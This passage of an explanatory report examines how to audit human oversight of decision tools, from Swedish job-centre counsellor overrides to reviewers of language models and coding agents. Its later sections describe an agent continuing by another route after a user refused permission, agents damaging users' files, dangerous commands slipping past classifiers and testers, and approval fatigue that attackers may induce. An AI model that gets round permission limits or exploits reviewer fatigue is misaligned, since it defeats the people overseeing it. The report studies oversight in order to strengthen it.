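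The share of people each counsellor left to search alone ranged from 71% to 97%. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a method that uses such differences to estimate the missing outcomes, and Rambjer applied it to the job centre. The method is easiest to follow with invented numbers.

Take only the people who score above some cutoff, whom the tool would leave to search alone. Three counsellors each see a random sample of them:

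| Counsellor | Share left to search alone | Share of those who find work |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 60% |
| Second | 90% | 58% |
| Third | 95% | 57% |

The first counsellor is choosier, so the people she leaves alone do better. Each additional 10 percentage points of people left alone lowers their employment rate by 2 points. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate that 56% of this group would have found work if a counsellor had left everybody in it alone, as the tool recommended. Repeating the calculation for many cutoffs gives the tool's result across the range of possible shares of people left alone. The auditor can then compare each counsellor with the tool at the same share.

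The method uses only people who searched alone, so it needs no assumption about whether programmes work. It does assume that the line has the right shape beyond the counsellor who left the largest share of people to search alone. In Sweden some counsellors left nearly everybody to search alone, so the line didn't have to extend far. In an office where every counsellor left about 70% to search alone, the estimate would be little better than a guess.

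People whom Swedish counsellors left to search alone were 1.3 percentage points less likely to find full-time work within six months than those the tool would have chosen if it had left the same share alone. Only 20% of counsellors did better than the tool. Counsellors were worse at reserving programmes for people who needed them, placing some who would have found work anyway and leaving others to search alone who then didn't find work.

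Comparing averages alone would have hidden this. Of the people counsellors left alone, 56.5% found work, and Rambjer estimates 56.6% for those the tool would have left alone. But counsellors moved more people into programmes. If they had moved the people with the poorest prospects, those who remained should have done clearly better than the tool's larger group, and they didn't.

The agency's cutoffs made the counsellors look better than they otherwise would have. Rambjer also compared the counsellors with the model's raw ranking, before the rising cutoffs distorted it. The counsellors' shortfall against that ranking was 2.2 points instead of 1.3, and only about 5% of them did better than the ranking. An audit should therefore test the model and the rule built on it separately. If it tests only the rule, counsellors may get credit for beating a tool that management has made worse.

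American judges did even worse when assessed by the same method. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges underperformed the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions, and most of these judges did no better than random. The remaining 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events, than the other judges.

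The Swedish result is harder to call a failure, because nobody had said how to weigh jobseekers' need against what they would gain from a course, and counsellors may have favoured those who would gain more. If they chose well, more people should have ended up in work overall.

### Did overriding put more people in work?

To test this, Rambjer compared jobseekers who happened to meet counsellors with different override rates. She calculated each counsellor's rate from their other cases, so a jobseeker's own case could not affect it. She also held constant the share of people the tool would have left to search alone.

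Jobseekers whose counsellor overrode more often were less likely to be in full-time work six months later. At the mean override rate, the estimated share in full-time work was 1.4 percentage points lower than it would have been with no overrides. For every 1,000 decisions, counsellors overrode about 135 and 14 fewer people were in full-time work, a net loss of roughly one job for every ten overrides.

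After 12 months, the estimated loss was 0.7 points and no longer statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 2.1 points to a gain of 0.7, so either a lasting loss or a small benefit is possible. The interval is wide partly because fewer than half of the cases had 12 months of data. The results look worse for earnings than for employment. At the mean override rate, total earnings were about 3% lower over both six and 12 months.

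The programmes themselves could explain an early loss, because people have less time to look for work while they attend a course. Economists call this the lock-in effect. Counsellors put more people on programmes than the tool recommended, so their decisions would look bad at six months even if the courses helped people find work later. When Rambjer left out everyone on a programme at six months, the loss shrank by only about a sixth. She also found that most of the loss came from which people the counsellors chose, and less from how many. But leaving out current participants is an imperfect test, because overrides partly determined who was on a programme, and a language course or vocational training can take well over a year to help people find work.

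The results for each direction of override would be the most useful for changing the rules. The estimates suggest that overrides into programmes lowered employment at six months and overrides out of them raised it. But neither estimate is statistically significant, even with more than 130,000 decisions, so they can't justify a rule that allows one kind of override and forbids the other.

The study has other limits for a service that wants to learn from it. Rambjer counted people as employed only if their monthly pay reached about 17,800 kronor, so a parent who found the part-time job she wanted could count the same as somebody with no job. Other definitions of employment didn't change the conclusion about need. The sample left out people under 25, some people with earlier long-term unemployment and everybody whose case a local office decided. Those groups include many of the people about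 whom a conversation might reveal most.

The October 2025 version is a working paper, and the case counts differ slightly between some of its tables. It became the first paper in a doctoral thesis that Rambjer defended in June 2026. Uppsala University's *Lovisa Rambjer defended her doctoral thesis on 1 June* (2026) repeats the main conclusion that overrides made targeting less accurate and lowered employment.

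### Planning the comparison in advance

Few services could repeat this study. Many give each jobseeker a permanent counsellor, often chosen by district or occupation, so a counsellor's poor results may reflect a nearby factory closure rather than the counsellor's decisions. A service that plans its audit before launch can arrange to assign jobseekers to counsellors at random.

The simplest way is to show the recommendation in only some cases. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. After the first meeting, counsellors recorded how long they expected each jobseeker to stay unemployed. The software then showed them the tool's prediction for a randomly chosen half of their cases. The main sample covers 3,183 jobseekers and 86 counsellors between October 2013 and February 2014. Because each counsellor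 worked both with and without predictions, differences between counsellors could not distort the comparison.

A service can also randomise which staff get access to the tool. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills did this with child protection workers who decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Access to the tool reduced maltreatment-related hospital admissions, especially among disadvantaged groups, according to Stockholm University's *New Working Paper*. This is a useful counterweight to the Swedish result, because workers with the tool did better than workers without it.

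But Grimon and Mills compared people who had a tool with people who didn't, while Rambjer compared people who had a tool with the tool alone. Both results could hold in the same office, because counsellors might make better decisions with the tool than without it but still do worse than the tool when they override it. A service needs the first comparison to decide whether to buy a tool, and the second to decide how freely counsellors may override it.

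Randomly cancelling some overrides would answer the second question directly, but it would deprive the affected jobseekers of the human decision that the law protects, so a service can hardly do it where the stakes are high. A milder option is to choose at random when the counsellor considers both decisions equally good.

The remaining obstacle is sample size. If about half of jobseekers find work, an audit needs around 20,000 people in each of two groups to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 percentage points. A small country would need years to collect that many, and a single job centre never could. Smaller services can pool their data or rely more on the checks that don't need employment outcomes.

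### Differences between groups

An audit should repeat the earlier steps for different groups of jobseekers, because similar override rates can hide opposite effects. Sweden's figures for men and women are a good example:

| Group | Tool recommended a programme | Counsellors assigned one | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8.4% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Women | 9.7% | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Born in Sweden | 6.6% | 12.7% | 12% |
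| Immigrants | 16.1% | 15.3% | 18% |

Counsellors overrode almost exactly the same share of recommendations for men and women. The tool had recommended programmes for women slightly more often than for men, and the overrides reversed that difference. Rambjer counts the reversal as a new bias against women. An equality officer who saw only the last column would have missed it.

At the mean override rate, closing most of the tool's gap between immigrants and people born in Sweden seems to have lowered employment among the Swedish-born by about 1.6 percentage points at six months. Rambjer concludes that immigrants' employment was unaffected, but the estimate is too imprecise to show this. It is a loss of about 0.9 points, with a margin of two points either way, so overrides may have hurt both groups equally.

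The overall figures were misleading in Barcelona too. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and Galdón-Clavell found that this difference was not statistically significant. For full-time vacancies, however, analysts shortlisted 9.0% of the women the system had matched and 11.9% of the men. Women did slightly better than men for part-time work. The data didn't include qualifications or experience, so part of the gap could reflect differences between the candidates.

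The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also narrowed, from about 6.5 percentage points in men's favour in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. If both rates had halved, the gap would still have been about 3.3 points, so something else must have changed as well, but the records can't show what. Galdón-Clavell sensibly concludes that agencies should track such figures continuously rather than rely on one audit.

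Her audit also found no candidates aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may never have registered, searches or employers may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them when preparing the data. An analysis of overrides would not have revealed this, since nobody can override a recommendation about a person who isn't in the system. Auditors should therefore start by comparing who appears in the log with who should appear there.

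### Checking the cases where nobody disagreed

Swedish counsellors agreed with the tool in about 113,000 cases. An audit of overrides alone leaves out all of these cases, and with them every error that counsellors missed. The missed errors may include the tool's worst. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

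Suppose the service draws 300 of these cases at random and gives them to a second counsellor, who sees neither the recommendation nor the first decision. She phones each jobseeker to check the facts. In 15 cases she finds something that should have changed the decision, such as a wrong occupation or an unrecorded illness. That is 5%, give or take about 2.5 points, so between roughly 2,800 and 8,500 of the 113,000 decisions probably have the same problem. If she instead finds nothing in all 300, the true share is very likely below 1%.

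The second counsellor should look for missed facts and wrongly applied rules. If she gives her own opinion of the person's prospects, the audit will compare one weak forecast with another. The service may also want to sample extra cases from people who were denied help, because a missed error harms them most. It then has to weight the results so that these cases don't distort the overall figure.

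### Seeded cases and proof of compliance

Seeded test cases avoid the selective labels problem because the service knows the right answer in advance. They are easy to insert where staff work from files. The service copies a closed case, changes the names and enters one clear mistake. For example, the tool might recommend coaching for a jobseeker whose file mentions a signed employment contract. The service also adds similar files with a correct recommendation.

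Job-centre counsellors also question jobseekers, which a test using a copied file can't reproduce. For remote meetings, the service could hire an actor to play the jobseeker and mention the contract only if the counsellor asks about work. Showing a wrong recommendation in a real case would be cheaper but much riskier, because somebody would have to intercept the decision before it took effect, and a real person's time and benefits would be at stake.

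The service should tell staff that it uses test cases but not which cases they are, and it should not use the results to rank individuals. If every counsellor gets four wrong recommendations, one who normally catches half of them will miss all four about one time in 16. Among 892 such counsellors, more than 50 would miss all four by chance and look incompetent despite being average. Results for a whole office or a new screen design are much more reliable.

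Seeded cases only measure whether counsellors catch errors that somebody thought to plant. They can't show whether a jobseeker would gain more from a forklift course than from coaching, because nobody knows the right answer. They complement the comparison of outcomes but can't replace it.

These audits could also help a service prove that it complies with the law. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of testing oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In the second, reviewers monitor the system for a set time, and the test measures whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap but may pass oversight that doesn't work.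 The empirical test needs specialists, its results may not carry over to another setting, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test when the checklist result is unclear. Poland shows the weakness of this trigger. Its software allowed overrides and logged them, so it would have clearly passed a checklist on those points, even though more than half of the staff never changed a profile. It would be better to require an empirical test before launch, after every major change to the model, and whenever the override rate is too low for reviewers to have caught a reasonable share of errors.

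Checklists are still useful for things that a document can prove. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. It calls for a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, what triggers an intervention, where to escalate a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A job centre could assemble this in a week, but it would still need the seeded cases to test whether the reviewer notices problems.

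### Who should get the results

Developers should receive the list of facts that counsellors repeatedly have to add, and management should receive the comparison between the model's raw ranking and management's own cutoffs. If managers see only that counsellors do worse than the tool, they may restrict overrides and leave the cutoffs unchanged.

Individual counsellors are harder to advise because their results are mostly noise. The average Swedish counsellor left around 128 people to search alone. With so few people, chance typically moves the employment rate by more than four percentage points, several times the average difference between counsellors and the tool. Rambjer therefore pulled each counsellor's result towards the average before comparing it with the tool, a correction called shrinkage. For example, if the average is 56.5% and true differences between counsellors are typically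 around two points, a counsellor with a rate of 62% is adjusted to about 57.4%. Most of the lead a manager would see in the unadjusted figure is therefore probably luck.

Groups of counsellors can be compared more safely. The Swedish counsellors who beat the tool had no more experience than the others and handled about as many cases. They overrode the tool slightly less often overall. They seem to have moved fewer people into programmes against its advice (5.2% of cases, compared with 9.2%) and more people out of them (6.7%, compared with 4.8%). Their clients were also more often in work, partly because Rambjer grouped counsellors by how many of the people they left alone found work. This pattern of overrides is worth discussing in training but is too weak to become an instruction.

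Feedback can also push counsellors in the wrong direction. In Fribourg, the predictions were meant to direct early support to people at risk of long unemployment. Counsellors instead put more effort into people who were predicted to find work quickly. These people were more likely to get a second meeting within a month, and they left unemployment sooner. Arni and Körtner doubt that this was the usual habit of picking the best candidates, because counsellors who saw no prediction had not favoured the people they considered easy to place.

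They suggest that counsellors were avoiding blame. Supervisors there regularly discussed results with staff. A counsellor can point to a poor forecast if the jobseeker stays unemployed, but looks at fault if the tool predicted three months and the person is still unemployed after six. The experiment didn't measure this motive, though this explanation fits the finding that the effect was strongest where the counsellor also expected a short spell of unemployment.

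An audit that sends every counsellor a list of clients who took longer than predicted would recreate the same pressure. It would be safer to tell counsellors privately which facts they missed in the seeded cases, and how clients fared after overrides across the service, grouped by the reason given. A counsellor who learns how few of the people who declined coaching found full-time work can tell that to the next jobseeker who wants to decline it.

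## Whether the lessons hold for more capable AI

Four features of job centres allowed counsellors to improve on a profiling tool, and researchers to find out whether they did:

- The reviewer can learn facts the system lacks, usually by asking the jobseeker.
- The output is simple, typically one of three categories.
- Decisions come at human pace, one interview at a time.
- Outcomes later show who was right, at least on average, because tax records reveal who found work.

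Even job centres only partly met these conditions, since some interviews were rushed and nobody could see what would have happened under a different decision. Newer systems fall much further short of them. A large language model writes text on request, such as a draft assessment of a jobseeker. An agent, usually a language model with access to software tools, carries out a task in many steps, such as searching records, changing files and sending messages.

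### How employment services use language models

France Travail, the French public employment service, committed €18.7 million to AI from 2023 to 2025. That is more than twice the amount from the state's central digital directorate, according to IGAS's *AI and the public administration* (2026), a report by French government inspectorates. Two of its tools, ChatFT and MatchFT, run on models from the French company Mistral. JILPT (2025), a Japanese labour research institute, describes ChatFT as mainly a writing aid and MatchFT as support for exchanges between counsellors and jobseekers. Mistral AI's *France Travail empowers job seekers with AI* (2026) adds that staff use language models to summarise jobseekers' histories and interests, and a chatbot to look up labour law and allocation rules.

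A leaflet from the trade union federation Solidaires (2024) describes pilots that went further, starting in two regions in May 2024. One tool, Neo, suggested updates to the agency's records based on what a counsellor had written after an interview. Another, Gojob, picked the best candidate for a vacancy and contacted that person directly, with no obvious point at which a counsellor would check the choice. These were early trials, and the tools may have changed since. The OECD's *Improving Public Employment Services through Artificial Intelligence in France and Greece* reports that France Travail now wants to scale up its AI tools under an ethics charter.

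According to these accounts, none of the tools decides who gets a support programme. The Irish research institute NERI (2026) gathered the views of 63 policymakers, counsellors and unemployed people in Denmark, France, Ireland and Slovenia. It concluded that counsellors still apply their professional judgement to predictive information.

But a summary can affect a decision without recommending anything. Suppose Karin's file contains 12 pages of notes, and the summary says that she has long experience in travel and wants to return to work quickly. This is true, but it omits that she no longer wants to work in travel. A counsellor who reads only the summary may never correct the occupation in her record. The counsellor also has nothing to override, because the summary proposes no decision. Polish counsellors influenced profiles by how they recorded answers, and a tool like Neo could introduce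 errors at the same point, which an override rate would also miss.

Employment services are also losing the staff who would check the AI's output. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports that 62% of European employment services cut staff between 2023 and 2025.

### Testing the four conditions

The reviewer's own knowledge is the condition for effective oversight that holds up best as AI becomes more capable. A counsellor can still ask Karin whether she has a job lined up. But a language model can read free text, such as the notes about new jobs that Swedish staff had written in case files but not entered in the register. A system that used those notes would already have some of the information counsellors contributed, so they could add only facts that nobody has written down. The user of an agent has a different advantage, because she knows what she wanted done and what she must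 not lose, such as the folder that holds the only copy of her records.

The output of more capable AI is seldom simple. A page of text can reach the right conclusion from an invented fact, or the wrong conclusion from facts that are all correct, so the reviewer has to check it claim by claim. An agent's actions may be short but still hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, some of them among the 80, the request for approval did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

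Refusing an agent permission may not keep it within the limit a person intended. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests for permission. The agent then continued by another route, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, show what can happen when the pace rises. They followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The data cover 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer reached about twice its earlier level in the tenth month, and by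 then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and dealt with most of the extra ones by approving roughly twice as many without comment.

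The share of pull requests with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, but the total grew so much that the number with a comment rose by about two thirds, so reviewers weren't doing less work. The number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools, and its reviewers were skilled in the work they were checking, so the increase in unreviewed pull requests was mainly due to a shortage of human attention.

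Other software projects show a weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so it may be due more to who uses AI than to how reviewers treat AI-written code.

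The last condition concerns outcomes. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers undo a change only if somebody notices a problem, so the missing reviews may not have been needed, or problems may have gone unnoticed because fewer people were looking. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain. An employment service would know even less about the quality of its summaries, because tax records don't show whether a summary omitted something important.

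### If people struggled with three categories

Counsellors often did badly with a category on a screen, so people might do worse when the output is fluent, fast and more expert than they are. The strongest evidence for this comes from coding agents that ask permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. Like Poland's acceptance rate of 99.4%, this figure can't show whether people are reviewing anything, since most commands are harmless.

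Anthropic ran what amounts to a test with seeded cases. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command in 13.6% of cases, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. A separate AI classifier that judges each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

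The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of them. Requiring each command to pass both the automated check and a tester would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The 13.6% figure may not apply generally. The testers worked in an artificial environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default. And the experiment measured only how often people and the classifier caught dangerous commands, not how often they blocked harmless ones.

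People did much better in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 34 participants approved or refused an agent's actions one at a time. Each saw seven actions that went beyond what the task required, and together they approved 40% of them. They may have caught more than Anthropic's testers because the agent overstepped so often that they learned to look for it. Writing rules in advance was no substitute for reviewing individual actions, since participants who did that instead blocked 25 percentage points less overreach.

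Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

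Training also has limits. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of participants consulted the model.

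The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. Half the recommendations that group received were also wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. But the result shows that a course on critical evaluation didn't stop bad advice from doing harm.

Job-centre evidence is a limited guide to these cases, however. Many Polish counsellors could see that a profile was wrong, but their working conditions discouraged them from changing it. Output that is harder to judge adds a new problem to those conditions, and we can't use the Polish acceptance rate to estimate how large that problem will be.

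### If better systems need less correction

More capable AI also gives some reasons for optimism. Sweden's model predicted only modestly better than random classification. A reviewer using such a tool has to find many errors and can't safely rely on the rest of its output. A much more accurate system would leave fewer people with a wrong decision, even if the reviewer corrected nothing. If the system produces text, the reviewer can also ask it where a claim came from.

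A trial in cardiology gives this view some support. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant invented information in 6.5% of the model's responses. But the doctors overseeing the model identified most of these errors, and doctors working with the model made fewer errors overall. Many of the errors were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex, and the model corrected itself when doctors asked about them. These doctors had specialist knowledge and a manageable number of cases, so they were reviewing under much better conditions than someone who has to approve dozens of commands in an afternoon.

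AI can also do part of the checking. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review improved quality and speed. They used it to understand proposed changes and decide where to focus, but they also said that AI-written code left them with more to review, which could lead to fatigue and skipped reviews. Another advantage of automated checks is that developers can repair them. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases and recommended changes, the classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

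But a more capable system does not necessarily lead to better decisions by the people using it. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases either with a language model or with conventional resources only. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians therefore gained almost nothing from access to a system that outperformed them. In this they were more like the Swiss counsellors who ignored their tool than the Polish counsellors who deferred to theirs.

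This fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which adding a person tended to make results worse where the AI alone did better than the person alone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) concludes that improving the model may make the joint result worse. That could happen if people keep correcting the model as often as before when there are fewer errors worth correcting.

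Reviewers may also lose the ability to take over. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that the capacity for oversight decays precisely when the system is good. The paper presents a theoretical model of liability and does not measure skills, but a counsellor who has spent three years only editing drafts may find it hard to write an assessment when the system is down.

The people who gain most from a language model may also be the least able to check it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased answers removed much of that gain. A new counsellor could be in the same position, with good reason to use a model's draft but little experience to judge it by.

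Automated checks don't remove the need for people. The software developer Simon Willison points out that Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. If the checker and the agent run on the same model, they may also make the same mistakes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

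### When errors become rare

Improving a system changes what a reviewer's objection is worth, even if her skill stays the same. Suppose she catches 60% of errors (her hit rate) and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs (her false-alarm rate). The table compares two systems that each produce 1,000 outputs, assuming for simplicity that each case has only two possible decisions.

| | 10% of outputs are wrong | 0.5% of outputs are wrong |
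|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 5 |
| Errors she flags | 60 | 3 |
| Correct outputs she flags | 45 | about 50 |
| Share of her flags that are right | 57% | about 6% |
| Wrong decisions without review | 100 | 5 |
| Wrong decisions if every flag reverses the output | 85 | about 52 |

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the answer depends on how common errors were to begin with. With *e*, *h* and *f* again standing for the error, hit and false-alarm rates:

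share of flags that are right = eh / (eh + (1 − e)f)

The reviewer reduces the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 85 with the weaker system, but increases it from 5 to about 52 with the better one. For half of her flags to be right at an error rate of 0.5%, she could wrongly flag only about one correct output in 330.

A flag should therefore lead to a check instead of an automatic reversal. In the second column, someone would have to make about 53 checks to find three errors, or nearly 18 checks per error. That effort is worthwhile if an error leaves a person without income and a phone call can settle the question, but not if the error is a clumsy sentence in an email.

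Adding a second reviewer makes the flags more reliable but lets more errors through. Suppose a colleague with the same two rates checks only the flagged cases, and her mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. About 42% of the flags she confirms will be right, up from 6%. But the two reviewers together will catch only 36% of the errors, because each misses 40% of the errors she sees.

The 60% hit rate is optimistic if errors are rare. Anthropic's testers became less alert as they saw more harmless requests. A better agent gives users fewer reasons to object, so it may also make them less likely to object when they should. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this approval fatigue and reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it deliberately.

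Asking for approval less often may therefore catch more dangerous actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that sending her every action can be less safe than sending her fewer. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose a filter sends the reviewer only a tenth of an agent's actions, including 70% of the dangerous ones. If she stays as alert as the testers were early on, she catches 17% of those, or about 12% of all dangerous actions. If she had to review every action, she would catch only about 5% late in a long session. Both rates are poor, but the filter more than doubles the number of dangerous actions caught and cuts approval requests by 90%.

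With agents, the share of flags that are right also depends on whether the reviewer judges each step or the whole task. If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, a task with 80 steps has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. If the reviewer could judge complete tasks with the same hit and false-alarm rates, 86% of her flags would be right. She would probably miss more errors in a long task, and some wrong steps do no harm, so this overstates the benefit of reviewing whole tasks.

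Still, people seem to engage more when they review larger units of work. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests for permission. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure errors caught. But a plan describes what the agent intends to achieve, which the user knows something about, whereas she may not understand a command at all.

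### Which lessons carry over

The table sorts the main lessons from job centres by how well they apply to language models and agents.

| Lesson | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which errors the reviewer should catch | Yes | Nobody can check every claim in a long text or every step of a long task |
| Don't treat a high approval rate as proof of review or of rubber-stamping | Yes | Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so careful and careless reviewers both approve most of them |
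| Test reviewers with known errors | Yes | Planted commands showed what the 97% approval rate could not |
| Give reviewers time and don't reward volume | Yes | AI increases output much faster than an organisation can add reviewers |
| Record overrides | With changes | People edit drafts and interrupt agents, so the log has to include both |
| Ask for the reviewer's view first | With changes | Writing a full assessment would make the draft pointless, so ask for a few key facts |
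| Tell reviewers the tool's known limits | With changes | A service that uses another company's model may have to discover the limits itself |
| Direct attention to cases near the cutoff | With changes | Text and actions have no cutoff, so sort them by possible harm and whether somebody can undo it |
| Have a person approve every decision before it takes effect | Not for agents' individual steps | There are too many, and people stop reading them |
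| Use a model simple enough to explain exactly | No | A large language model can't fit on a flowchart |
| Compare each reviewer with the tool acting alone | Rarely | Rambjer's method needs thousands of similar yes-or-no decisions with a recorded outcome |

For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank to translate the AI Act into questions for developers. They found that a company building a recruitment system on someone else's language model may struggle to get the technical information it needs to show compliance. The organisation using that system then struggles to oversee it. An employment service that buys such a tool can't simply pass the supplier's warnings on to counsellors, because the supplier may not know what to warn about.

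It can test the tool on its own files instead. For summaries, a second counsellor could read 200 complete files without seeing the summaries and list the facts that matter for each decision. Comparing these lists with the summaries would show how often the model leaves out relevant facts, and which kinds. If it regularly misses health problems that counsellors mention only in passing, the screen can include a reminder to ask about health.

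Seeded cases for summaries should include omissions as well as false statements. The counsellor may notice a false statement on the screen because it contradicts what the jobseeker says, but an omission gives her nothing to react to. The service could take a closed case, remove the signed employment contract from its summary but leave it in the file, and record whether the counsellor finds it before she decides.

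An employment service can seldom compare a counsellor with a language model acting alone, but it can test whether the model helps. Fribourg randomly showed or hid a prediction in each case, and a service could do the same with the model's summaries. It could then compare cases with and without a summary by how often a second counsellor finds a fact that the first one missed, instead of waiting for employment outcomes.

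Agents need a different division of labour. A person can approve the plan, software can limit which records the agent may open, and an automated check can examine each step. The person then steps in for a few actions and can stop the agent at any time. Experienced users of coding agents already seem to be moving this way. According to the Singapore Consensus, they approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often.

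Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment suggests that this works only if requests for approval are rare enough for people to read them. In a job centre, an agent might book an interview without asking, but a counsellor would have to confirm before it closed a case or reported a missed appointment that could cost somebody their benefits. The confirmation screen should show the consequence for the jobseeker and the evidence for it, such as "This will stop Karin's payments from Monday. She did not attend on 4 May", so that the counsellor can check whether Karin had called in sick.
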